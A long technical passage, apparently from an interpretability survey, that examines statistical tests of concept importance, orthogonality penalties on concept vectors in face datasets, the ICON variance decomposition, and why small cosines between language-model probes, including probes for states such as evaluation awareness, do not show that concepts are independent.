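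Whether a concept's coefficient is zero doesn't determine whether the classifier's score is marginally independent of that concept. In the photographs, "road" has a coefficient of zero when "wheels" is also included, but it is still marginally important. In the two-channel brain recording, the noise channel has a coefficient of −1, but the classifier's score is independent of it.

Candès and colleagues show why the rule excludes cases where the other scores determine Z_j. In their counterexample, X₁ is normally distributed, X₂ is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂. The coefficient of X₂ is 1, but X₂ adds no information about the outcome once X₁ is known.

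When each concept's score can be calculated from the others, every concept is conditionally unimportant. Suppose the list for the photographs contains "wheels", "road" and "traffic scene", with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two scores determine the third, so even "wheels" is conditionally unimportant, although the classifier's answer depends only on wheels. The same happens whenever each vector in a list is a weighted sum of the others, which is unavoidable with 4,751 concepts in a space of about a thousand dimensions. Conditional importance is informative only for shorter lists or for scores with some independent variation.

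Short lists have the opposite problem. Teneggi and Sulam use about 20 concepts, and 20 vectors can't generally reproduce a class's weights in hundreds of dimensions. We can write

w = β₁c₁ + … + β_m c_m + r,

where the remainder r is orthogonal to every concept vector. The class score then contains the extra term r·H, which may depend on Z_j even when the other concept scores are known. A concept with β_j = 0 can therefore be conditionally important. Ruling this out because r·c_j = 0 would repeat the original mistake of treating orthogonality as independence.

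### Synthetic data with known answers

Teneggi and Sulam first checked the tests on artificial data. They drew Z₁ and Z₂ from normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and set Z₃ to Z₁ plus standard normal noise. The output was a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of

β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃,

plus a little noise. They ran each test on 100 draws of 1,000 samples with α = 0.05.

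When β₂ = 0, the output is independent of Z₂, and the marginal test rejected independence in fewer than 5% of the draws. As β₂ increased, the test rejected more often and sooner. It was somewhat slower and less sensitive with a linear kernel than with a Gaussian one.

When β₁ = 0, Z₁ is conditionally unimportant, though it can still be marginally important through Z₃. With the Gaussian kernel, the conditional test kept false rejections within the 5% limit and detected larger values of β₁ faster. With the linear kernel, it never rejected for any β₁. Teneggi and Sulam explain that this kernel can give different distributions the same summary, in which case more data would not help. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unimportant unless the test could have detected the dependence.

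The local test used the product Z₂Z₃. If an observation has Z₃ = 0, its Z₂ value does not affect the output. With both kernels, the test kept false alarms within the limit when Z₃ = 0 and rejected faster as Z₃ moved away from zero in either direction.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated 50,000 images of coloured handwritten digits and trained a neural network to count each kind, which it did with over 99% accuracy. The number of red threes had a 90% chance of being the higher of two possible values if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives was at least 3, and a 10% chance otherwise. The marginal test correctly found that the predicted number of red threes was independent of blue twos and purple sevens. The conditional test needed more data, and with only 100 samples it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

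The local test found green fives important to the count of red threes only in images with orange threes. Grad-CAM, which highlights the pixels behind a prediction, marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam regard this as a shortcoming of pixel-based explanations, since users can't see the dependence on green fives from such a map.

But a model that counted red threes perfectly and ignored everything else would produce the same test results, because the two counts are related in the images. The pixel map and the test could both be correct, since the map is meant to show what the network relies on and the test measures what its output varies with. An auditor would want to know both if the green fives stood for a sensitive attribute.

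### Animals, birds and everyday objects

The real-image experiments used eight vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 images of 50 species, annotated with 85 attributes such as "stripes" and "flippers". For each of the ten species that the models classified best, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 concepts, ten listed in the annotations as present and ten as absent. Imagenette contains 13,394 images from ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches and golf balls. It has no concept annotations, so Teneggi and Sulam took 20 words from an automatic method for describing CLIP representations.

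They compared the two population-level tests with a post-hoc bottleneck, ranking its concepts by the absolute size of their coefficients. The table shows how well each method's top ten concepts matched the AwA2 annotations, and how well the rankings agreed between models on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Match with annotations, AwA2 | Agreement between models, AwA2 | Agreement between models, Imagenette |
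|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Conditional test | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Bottleneck coefficients | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The tests did better than the coefficients in every column, but the match with the annotations is weak. The F₁ score used here combines the share of selected concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that are selected. When ten of 20 concepts are correct and a method picks ten, the two shares are equal, and random picks score 0.5 on average. The bottleneck's score of 0.53 is close to guessing, and the conditional test's 0.57 is not much better. The marginal test's score ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 across models.

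A perfect method would also probably not score 1. The annotations record which attributes a species has, whereas the tests check whether the class score varies with the concept score. A giant panda has no flippers, but images with high "flippers" scores may get low panda scores, which would make the concept marginally important. Most concepts were found to be marginally important, so the ranking depended largely on how fast the tests rejected. The conditional tests rejected less often and more slowly.

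Another disadvantage of the bottleneck is that it replaces the classifier it is meant to explain. Its accuracy was 95.1% on AwA2 and 95.9% on Imagenette, compared with 99.5% and 99.0% for the original models. Its coefficients also describe how concepts relate to the true labels, while the tests examine the original classifier's output.

The CUB dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, annotated with 312 attributes such as "has orange bill". Teneggi and Sulam applied the local test to 14 concepts for each of 100 photographs. The F₁ score was 0.93 when S contained one or two other concepts and 0.88 when it contained four. Agreement between the models' rankings ranged from 0.81 to 0.84.

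This experiment replaced the concept scores with human annotations, which were the same for all eight models, so its much better numbers are not evidence that CLIP's concept vectors work. The researchers had also chosen the seven "present" concepts because they were unusually common in the bird's species, which makes them easy to detect. When they ran the local test on Imagenette with scores from the text encoder, agreement between rankings fell to 0.53–0.59, and the models agreed on whether a concept was important in only 67–71% of cases.

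### Estimating the substitute scores

The guarantee for the conditional test assumes that substitute scores come from the correct distribution, which is unknown for real images. Teneggi and Sulam estimate it by picking an image at random, with more weight on images whose other scores are similar, and adding noise to its score for concept j. They set the weights so that the estimate effectively averages over 2,000 images.

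This is a wide neighbourhood for Imagenette, whose training split has 9,469 images, or about 950 per class. If the sampler uses that split, the "similar" images effectively make up a fifth of it, or about two classes' worth. Teneggi and Sulam note that as the neighbourhood grows, the substitute scores become more like draws from the whole population. Such substitutes no longer relate to the other concepts as the real scores do. The test can then reject because the concepts are correlated, even if the concept being tested adds no information about the output.

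He and Sutherland (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, using three earlier betting tests that rely on the same kind of substitute. One task was to test whether a full image gives information about an object's shape that a cropped version does not. When the crop already contained the whole object, the full image added none, but the tests' false rejection rates quickly approached 100%. With more data, a test becomes better at detecting the errors in its own substitutes. The study did not include Teneggi and Sulam's test, but that test makes the same assumption.

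He and Sutherland's test predicts both quantities from the known ones, instead of using substitutes, and bets on whether the prediction errors are related. It produced far fewer false alarms, though its guarantee is also approximate. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that without further assumptions, no test can limit false alarms for all continuous distributions and still have useful power to detect conditional dependence.

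*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) also relies on prediction errors. It objects that Teneggi and Sulam correct for multiple tests only across a small set of concepts chosen in advance. Its method searches groups of units inside a network, starting with a whole layer and dividing a group only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for it. The paper applies the method to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. The test can miss dependence that is positive in some inputs and negative in others, because it checks whether prediction errors are correlated on average.

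### The choice of images and the meaning of the concept vector

Even an exact test's result applies only to the population tested. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed that the choice of images can also affect other measures of concept importance. They trained a skin cancer classifier on images without a synthetic microscope-lens artifact and added the artifact only to the images used for auditing, so the model could not have learned to use it as a shortcut. Yet as the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 in the audit images, the artifact's share of the importance assigned by linear probes rose to as much as 12%. With their own method, which divides a representation's variance among concepts, the share stayed below 1%. A marginal test of the output would be affected in the same way as the probes, because a model that recognises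 melanoma gives higher scores to melanoma images, where the artifact is more common. Rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct for those images but would not show that the model had learned a shortcut.

Teneggi and Sulam also acknowledge that the model may not represent a user's concepts well. Scores based on text vectors have some practical support. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses the cosine between an image and a concept's text as evidence that the concept is present. Another explanation method did better on several benchmarks when it used this evidence instead of automatically generated captions, but that doesn't establish that each score measures the concept it is named after.

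*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports an average cosine of 0.65 between its trained concept vectors and the text vectors of the same concepts, and interprets this as evidence that the trained vectors preserve the concepts' meaning. But the text vectors of two different concepts had an average cosine of 0.69, so 0.65 is not by itself evidence of a shared meaning. Each trained vector may still be closer to its own concept's text vector than to any other, and testing this would be more informative.

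The paper also tests whether CLIP uses the concepts. Removing the ten largest concept contributions from the reconstructed class score changed 16.9% of 5,000 predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The paper presents this as evidence that the concepts cause CLIP's decisions. However, subtracting the ten largest contributions from the score is bound to lower it more than subtracting ten at random. The result shows which concepts contribute most to the reconstructed score, but the experiment didn't change any concepts in the images.

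## Face photographs: making correlated concept vectors orthogonal

CLIP's text vectors for different concepts are seldom orthogonal, and vectors learned from photographs in which concepts occur together often aren't either. Some researchers therefore force such vectors to be orthogonal. A common test case is CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people according to *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023). Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling", "moustache" and "wearing necktie".

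Rane and colleagues note that beards and neckties in CelebA occur together almost only in pictures of men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) report in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that the vectors learned for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions, which they attribute to the two often occurring together. But the labels for neckties and facial hair are only weakly correlated. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) gives correlations of 0.060 to 0.103 between them, compared with 0.330 between "necktie" and "male".

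### Similar vectors from weakly correlated labels

Two concept vectors can be similar just because both concepts are correlated with a third. Suppose 200 photographs show 100 women and 100 men. Of the men, 4 have both a necktie and a moustache, 16 have only a necktie, 16 have only a moustache and 64 have neither. The women have neither. The network represents each photograph by three numbers, each 1 or 0, for "male", "necktie" and "moustache".

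Neckties and moustaches are independent among the men, but over all 200 photographs their correlation is 0.11, close to the values in CelebA. The average representation is (1, 1, 0.2) with a necktie and (0.44, 0, 0.09) without one, so the difference of means for "necktie" is (0.56, 1, 0.11). For "moustache" it is (0.56, 0.11, 1). The cosine between them is 0.40, mostly because both contain the difference between men and women. A real network responds to many features that differ between the sexes, such as hair and make-up. If "male" took the value 3 instead of 1 to account for this, the cosine would rise to 0.79 without any change in the labels.

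Errors in the labels can make this worse. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found no necktie in 30% of 500 cropped photographs labelled as showing one, perhaps because the original annotators had seen more of the picture. It also found no beard in 39% of 500 photographs labelled as bearded. A vector learned from such examples depends even more on whatever else the men in them have in common.

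### The orthogonality penalty

Erogullari and colleagues start from the pattern of each concept's label. For a representation h and a label t that is 1 or −1, they choose the vector c and a constant vector b to minimise the sum over photographs of

‖h − tc − b‖².

The solution for c is half the difference of means. Each concept gets its own solution, so nothing keeps the vectors apart. Their method fits all n concepts together and minimises

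L = L_pattern + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_pattern adds up the first loss over all concepts, C has one concept vector in each row, and I is the identity matrix. The double bars mean that one squares every entry of the matrix and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts, counting each pair twice. The two vectors in the example would incur a penalty of 2 × 0.40² = 0.32. To concentrate on particular pairs, one can multiply their entries by a number β before squaring.

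Erogullari and colleagues applied this to two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, using CelebA and artificial pictures of 50 kinds of bird. In the bird pictures, they correlated beaks with tails, typically by giving the same tail to 70% of the birds with a certain beak. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were completely or almost orthogonal, and on average they still separated photographs with and without their concepts nearly as well as before. The effect varied by concept, and in VGG16 "pale skin" became easier to detect while "young" became harder.

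When the penalty's weight α was between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became orthogonal without losing accuracy, and small values slightly improved it. Accuracy collapsed at much larger values, because almost any set of orthogonal vectors satisfies the penalty, whether or not the vectors relate to the concepts.

Which concepts are on the list matters too. In the example with 200 photographs, suppose we fit only "necktie" and "moustache". The orthogonal vectors of length 1 with the smallest pattern loss are

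(0.41, 0.91, −0.09) and (0.41, −0.09, 0.91).

The new vectors have an inner product of zero, but both still contain a large "male" component. When the original vectors were scaled to length 1, this component was 0.48, so the penalty has hardly reduced it. Moving a representation along the new "necktie" vector will still make the face more masculine. If we add "male" as a third concept, the best orthogonal vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the problem disappears. CelebA has a label for "male", which may be one reason the penalty works well there. Most data sets don't have a label for everything that accompanies a concept.

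The clean result also depends on the network storing the three attributes along orthogonal axes. If adding a moustache changed the representation along (0.5, 0, 1), no orthogonal set of vectors could include both that direction and (1, 0, 0). The penalty would then replace an accurate direction with an inaccurate one.

### Editing faces and removing a shortcut

When two concept vectors are orthogonal, moving h along one doesn't change the other's score, just as it doesn't change the score of a classifier orthogonal to the vector h moves along. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that features can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal. This is true if the same vector is used both to change a feature and to measure it, but it can fail if the vectors differ. In Garg and colleagues' example, the representation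 vectors for "cat" and "happy" are at 45° to each other, yet moving h along either one doesn't change the other feature's probe score.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the new vectors in a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a face as a vector and can turn an altered vector back into a picture. Moving along the original "necktie" vector added a necktie, but sometimes also a moustache or eyeglasses. Judging example pictures by eye, they found that the orthogonal vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. Checking the output is necessary because a network's later layers can mix concepts that were separate in an earlier one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), changing one concept in a small language model also changed probe scores for unrelated concepts.

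Their test on shortcuts is more controlled. Before training VGG16 to recognise blond hair, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs with blond hair and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The network learned to use the timestamp, and its accuracy was poor when every test photograph had one.

To suppress the shortcut, they removed the component of each representation along the timestamp's vector. With the original vector, accuracy improved slightly on the stamped photographs but fell sharply on clean ones. This is probably because the timestamp's difference of means has a blond hair component, so removing it also removes evidence for the right answer. With the orthogonal vector (α = 1, β = 100), the network did well on both sets.

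Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage for many types of concept vector in *SwordBench*, but did not test the penalty itself. They trained a classifier to recognise men from the representations of DINOv2, an image model, then removed each of the other 39 CelebA concepts in turn. Removing a concept from photographs that don't contain it should change nothing, so any loss of accuracy on those photographs is damage.

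| Type of concept vector | Highest cosine with another concept | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| AurA on sparse features | 1.00 | 0.01 |

All the numbers are averages over concepts. The cosines between concept vectors are a poor guide to the side effects of removing them. The first three rows suggest that removing similar vectors causes damage, as it does in the 200 photographs, where removing the component along the "necktie" difference of means lowers the "male" coordinate of a man without a necktie from 1 to 0.77. But the last two rows don't follow this pattern. AurA weights each coordinate by how well it detects the concept by itself and ignores those that do no better than chance. Its vectors are at least as similar as the differences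 of means are, yet removing them did little harm. In the last row, researchers applied AurA to the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features out of many. The resulting vectors were almost identical for different concepts, and removing them caused the least damage.

Removing a direction can do little damage and still leave much of the concept in place. In another test, Zaigrajew and colleagues printed faint words over photographs, such as "husky" over cats, which made a classifier using SigLIP's image representations less accurate. Removing the support vector machine's direction recovered 61% of the lost accuracy for the cats and 31% for goldfish with the word "church". Removing the difference of means recovered 89% and 81%.

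We would expect this from the distinction between filters and patterns. In the two-channel brain recording, the signal moves the data along (1, 0) and its filter is (1, −1). Removing the component along the filter turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), so the data still vary with the signal. Removing the component along the pattern would remove the signal completely, but in photographs of faces the pattern also contains everything correlated with the concept. Erogullari and colleagues use their penalty to try to remove these correlated features while keeping the rest of the pattern.

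### The photographs stay the same

Making the vectors orthogonal changes how researchers describe the representations, but not which attributes occur together. The pure "necktie" vector (0, 1, 0) is orthogonal to the weights (0, 0, 1) of a classifier that detects moustaches, and the classifier doesn't rely on neckties. Among the 200 photographs, it still detects a moustache in 20% of those with a necktie and 9% of those without. A classifier that detects men, with weights (1, 0, 0), detects a man in all the photographs with a necktie and 44% of the rest.

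The same holds for the real photographs. A classifier that reproduced CelebA's "male" labels perfectly would label photographs with a necktie "male" more often than those without, whatever the angle between its weights and the necktie vector, because the "male" and necktie labels have a correlation of 0.330. Erogullari and colleagues' training penalty pushes the cosines between concept vectors toward zero, so cosines near zero after training are not evidence about how the concepts are related in the data, although they write that such cosines "suggest orthogonality and independence".

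A measure in *SwordBench* has a similar problem. To test whether concepts are independent, Zaigrajew and colleagues remove one concept's direction and check how well another concept's vector still detects its own concept. They take the worst case over all removed concepts. On CelebA, the support vector machine's vectors kept 97% of their original detection score and the differences of means kept 82%. But suppose the two vectors, c and a unit vector v, are exactly orthogonal. Then

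c·(h − (v·h)v) = c·h,

so every photograph keeps its score and the measure is 100%. A set of random orthogonal vectors would pass as easily as a set of accurate ones. The measure does show that removing one concept won't disturb a detector for the other, which is useful when removing several in turn.

### Accurate probes that miss their concept

The penalty controls the angles between concept vectors, while the pattern loss is supposed to make each vector represent its concept. Erogullari and colleagues check this by how well the vector separates photographs with and without the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, however, probes trained without any pictures of their object were nearly as accurate as normal ones, which gives reason to doubt this check.

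Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested probes on pictures in which they had replaced the background with a random one. A probe that had learned "horse" should still find the horse, but one that had learned "pasture" instead should fail. Ordinary probes, trained on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, fell from 83% accuracy to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Differences of means fell from 80% to 54%. The edited pictures look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. However, probes trained to mark the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, which suggests that much of the other probes' accuracy came from the background.

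By this test, these outline-based probes matched their concepts best, but their vectors were also the most similar to each other, with an average cosine of 0.34. Vectors trained jointly on outlines and labels had the lowest average cosine, 0.06, and did slightly worse on the new backgrounds than ordinary probes. When the researchers made all the probes ignore an object's position in the picture, the outline-based probes again did best, with 61%, but their average cosine was now 0.06. The cosine between concept vectors therefore didn't reliably show which vectors matched their concepts.

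Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues doubt that a general orthogonality penalty would help much. A space with thousands of dimensions has so many nearly orthogonal vectors that the penalty hardly narrows the choice, unless many concepts are trained together. They think removing a specific unwanted component is more promising. For "car", they trained a second probe only on the first probe's false positives, then subtracted the first probe's component along the second. Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in pictures generated to match the resulting vector.

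### Dividing variance among correlated concepts

We can also keep the correlations and decide which concept should get credit for what they share. In the original collection of 100 photographs, the classifier's score depends only on wheels, and the correlation between wheels and road is 0.6. By itself, "road" explains 0.6² = 36% of the score's variance, which is called its marginal R². A concept's partial R² measures its unique part, the share of the variance that would become unexplained if we dropped that concept and kept the others. It is zero for "road", because "wheels" already explains everything, and 64% for "wheels", because "road" alone would still explain 36%. That remaining 36% is shared between the two concepts.

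The road thus has a large shared part and no unique part. The shared part corresponds to its marginal importance, and the lack of a unique part corresponds to its lack of conditional importance. A conditional independence test would check for conditional importance without assuming linear relationships.

ICON, the method Rane and colleagues used to audit skin cancer classifiers, assigns shared variance to the concept that contributes most rather than reporting it separately. Concepts that are merely correlated with that one therefore get little or no credit. ICON works on a whole layer of a network as follows.

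1. Standardise all the coordinates of H and all the concept labels, including the outcome that the network predicts.
2. Find one weighted sum of the coordinates and one weighted sum of the labels that have the largest possible covariance, with the weights in each sum scaled to length 1.
3. Calculate how much of the layer's variance the weighted sum of labels explains through its partner.
4. Divide this amount among the labels by adding them to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight. Each label gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained.
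5. Subtract both weighted sums from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% to the total squared covariance.

The result is a division of the layer's variance,

1 = Imp(c₁) + … + Imp(c_m) + σ²,

where Imp is a concept's importance and σ² is the unexplained share.

In the wheels classifier, the weights of "wheels" and "road" are in the ratio 1 to 0.6 if we leave out the outcome. "Wheels" therefore comes first in the regression and is assigned all the importance.

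| Measure | Wheels | Road | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 1 | 0.36 | – |
| Partial R² | 0.64 | 0 | – |
| ICON | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |

Wheels determine the score completely, so the unexplained 11% is an artifact. The weighted sum in step 2 includes some "road", which makes it a worse predictor than "wheels" alone, and a single score leaves nothing for a second round. ICON is meant for layers with many coordinates. In simulations with known answers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement, its error on the last hidden layer was 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the next best method. For the single output score, partial R² had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.16).

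ICON tracked shortcuts well. Rane and colleagues trained ten skin cancer classifiers with the artificial microscope-lens artifact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. As this share increased, the accuracy gained from the artifact rose from 0.4 to 10.3 percentage points in the nine classifiers trained with the artifact. Across all ten, ICON's importance score for the artifact rose from about 0 to 0.44, while the scores from probes and concept vectors changed by only 0.02 to 0.15.

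The researchers also trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right 60.0% of the time. According to ICON, the participants' sex explained about 39% of the final layer's variance, and binge drinking explained almost none. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23 in these data. When the researchers retrained the network on data without this correlation, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its success had come from recognising sex. A linear probe had also ranked sex highly, but it ranked binge drinking, body mass index and several aspects of mental health highly too.

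Employment status is a real example of a concept with no unique part, in a second network that estimated people's age from brain scans. A probe could read employment status from the last hidden layer better than any of the other 29 concepts besides age, with a score of 0.36 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet its ICON importance was 0.000. Once age was known, employment status explained none of the remaining variance in the network's estimates. Retired people tend to be older, so the estimates differ between retired and employed people even if the network has learned nothing about employment.

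ICON left about 36% of the variance in the age estimates unexplained, which Rane and colleagues attribute to missing concepts or non-linear relationships. That figure is probably too high. The estimates accounted for 75% of the variance in true age, so the squared correlation between the estimates and true age is at least 0.75. Age alone must therefore explain at least 75% of the variance in the estimates, leaving at most 25% unexplained. ICON's figure for age was only 63%, an underestimate like the one for the wheels.

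## Language-model probes: reading small cosines as independence

The vectors for neckties and moustaches became orthogonal because researchers added a penalty to their training. With language models, researchers often find small cosines between probes trained separately and without such a penalty. This looks like better evidence that the concepts are unrelated, and several recent papers treat it that way.

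In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, a team at Shopee looked for six internal states in five language models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The states were evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise and intentionality, meaning here giving a precise answer rather than exploring the topic. For each state, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts that frame the same question in two ways. For evaluation awareness, one prompt presents the question as one whose answer will be scored, and the other presents it as a casual question from a friend.

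A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each producing a new representation. At every layer, the researchers used the representation of the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word) to train a logistic regression probe with a squared penalty on the weights. They trained each probe on 80% of the prompts and kept the layer whose probe did best on the other 20%.

They then calculated the cosines between the weight vectors for different states. The average absolute cosine was about 0.06 or less in every model. The largest, between evaluation awareness and intentionality in the 14-billion-parameter model, was 0.25. The researchers conclude that the six states are structurally independent. For one model, their appendix gives cosines for only three of the states, and so for only three of the 15 pairs.

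### Random directions as a baseline

Two directions drawn at random in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), or 0.011 in 5,120 dimensions. The table compares this baseline with averages calculated from the probes' published cosines.

| Model | Dimensions | Average probe accuracy | Mean absolute cosine, probes | Mean absolute cosine, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
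| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 63% | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 85% | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-30B (three states) | 2,048 | 100% | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4,096 | 100% | 0.049 | 0.012 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 5,120 | 74% | 0.037 | 0.011 |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the cosines are more than five times as large as those of random directions. The probability that two random vectors in 5,120 dimensions have a cosine beyond ±0.25 is below 10⁻⁶⁹, according to a bound that Garg and colleagues use. If this random baseline is right, the probes for evaluation awareness and intentionality are related, even though their cosine looks small.

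The cosines are closest to the baseline in the smallest model and in the model with only three states. The smallest model's probes hardly work, and its intentionality probe was right only 50% of the time, which is chance. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience expertise probe was right 43% of the time, and its cosines with the other five probes all round to 0.00. Cosines alone would make it look like the most independent of the six, even though it does not detect audience expertise.

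The baseline may be wrong, because representations don't vary equally in all dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) estimates that its data from a 70-billion-parameter model have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Random directions in 100 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.08, which is larger than any of the averages in the table. So a value of 0.06 could be well above chance or slightly below it, depending on how many dimensions the probes effectively use. Researchers could measure a better baseline by shuffling the labels, retraining the probes and recalculating the cosines.

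### Probes from different layers

The researchers chose the best layer separately for each state, so many of the cosines compare vectors from different layers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe for audience expertise comes from layer 18, and the other five come from layers 4 to 6, including those for evaluation awareness and perceived risk (both layer 6) and computational effort (layer 4).

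The audience expertise probe, from layer 18, has an average absolute cosine of 0.01 with the other five, about the same as random directions. The ten pairs of probes from layers 4 to 6 average 0.087 and include the two largest values, 0.25 and 0.16. Audience expertise may be more distinct than the other states, or its probe might have small cosines only because it comes from a much later layer. Comparing probes for the same state from layers 4 and 18 could help check this, but the published cosines include only one probe per state.

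Comparing layers also removes the one guarantee that orthogonality provides, which holds only when both vectors refer to the same representation. If one adds a vector v at layer 4 and computes a score with weights w at layer 18, the layers in between can turn the addition into a change along w, even if v and w are orthogonal.

The covariance formula also changes when the two scores come from different layers. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates at layer 4 and those at layer 18. A score with weights v at layer 4 and a score with weights w at layer 18 have covariance vᵀKw. K can differ from a multiple of the identity matrix even if the representations at both layers are isotropic, for example if the layers in between rotate them. Scores with orthogonal weights can then be correlated, which isotropy rules out within a single layer.

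### Nearly orthogonal filters with overlapping patterns

In the same study, the researchers also calculated the difference of means for each state. In a principal component analysis of the six differences, a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this component to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and argue that the probes pick out what is specific to each state.

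That is possible because a probe's weights are a filter and the difference of means is a pattern. Suppose two states have differences of means

δ₁ = (3, 1, 0) and δ₂ = (3, 0, 1).

The first coordinate is the shared signal, and the other two are specific to one state each. The cosine between the patterns is 9/10. Now suppose the first coordinate also varies a lot for other reasons, such as the topic of the question, so that within each condition the variances are 9, 1 and 1 and the covariances are zero. Linear discriminant analysis divides each coordinate of δ by its variance, which gives the weights

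w₁ = (⅓, 1, 0) and w₂ = (⅓, 0, 1).

The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors is only 0.1, because both put little weight on the noisy coordinate. Yet their scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each condition, since both scores still contain some of the first coordinate. Turning on the first state also raises the second probe's score by w₂·δ₁ = 1, half as much as turning on the state it is supposed to detect.

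In real language models, too, a probe's filter (its weights) can point in a very different direction from its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the two for 150 probes in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, while the pattern and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99. We can therefore infer little from the angle between two such filters about the angle between their patterns.

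However, the 68% to 97% figures may overstate how much the patterns overlap. The analysis used the raw differences, so a vector much longer than the others would dominate it even if orthogonal to all of them. If five orthogonal differences had length 1 and a sixth had length 10, the longest would account for 100/105 of their summed squared lengths, or 95%. Cosines between the six differences of means would show whether they point the same way.

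Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, avoided this problem by scaling their vectors to length 1. They had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, and took the difference of means for each contrast. The leading component accounted for 23% to 25% of the total across models, and in one model six components accounted for about 64%. The vectors thus share a few broad themes, the strongest of which roughly separates good from bad, but no single direction dominates.

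The simplest test for the six states would be to apply each probe to the prompts written for the other five. This would measure w₂·δ₁ directly, without assuming anything about angles.

Even that test would not show whether the states occur independently in practice. Each set of prompts varies one state at a time, so the data don't show how often, for example, prompts that look like exams also mention serious consequences. If they often do in some population, the two probes' outputs could be strongly dependent there, whatever the angle between the probe directions.

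### Two probes for the same concept

A small cosine is evidence that two probes detect different things only if two probes for the same thing would have a large one. They often don't when there are few training examples. With eight stories on each side of a contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues found that two independently estimated vectors for the same contrast had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The vectors already classified new stories well, scoring 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

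Noise in both vectors also shrinks the measured cosine between different concepts. Let r₁ be the cosine between two independent estimates of the first concept's vector, and r₂ the same for the second. If the noise is unrelated, the expected measured cosine between the two concepts is roughly the true cosine multiplied by √(r₁r₂). With r₁ = r₂ = 0.4, a measured cosine of 0.25 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.6. Scherbakov and colleagues made a correction of this kind before concluding that close neighbours, such as warmth and empathy, have distinct vectors.

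The study of six states reports no such agreement between repeated estimates. For Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout, every accuracy in its layer-by-layer tables is a multiple of 1/7, which suggests the probes were tested on seven prompts instead of 80 and trained on fewer than 30. If so, the perfect accuracy for Qwen3-235B means seven correct answers out of seven, and the weight vectors could be very noisy.

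*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) addresses the same problem for probes trained on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions. It retrains each probe on 200 random resamples of the training pairs and calls the direction stable if the average cosine with the original is above 0.8. The check is useful but lenient, because every resample is drawn from the same pairs. Splitting the data in half, as Scherbakov and colleagues did, is stricter.

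Training probes for the same concept on different data can lower their cosine even further. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained a probe on each of two kinds of images that test whether a model recognises an object's orientation. The cosine between the two probes was at most 0.20 in any model, less than the 0.25 between evaluation awareness and intentionality. If 0.25 were low enough to establish independence, these two probes for orientation would be independent of each other.

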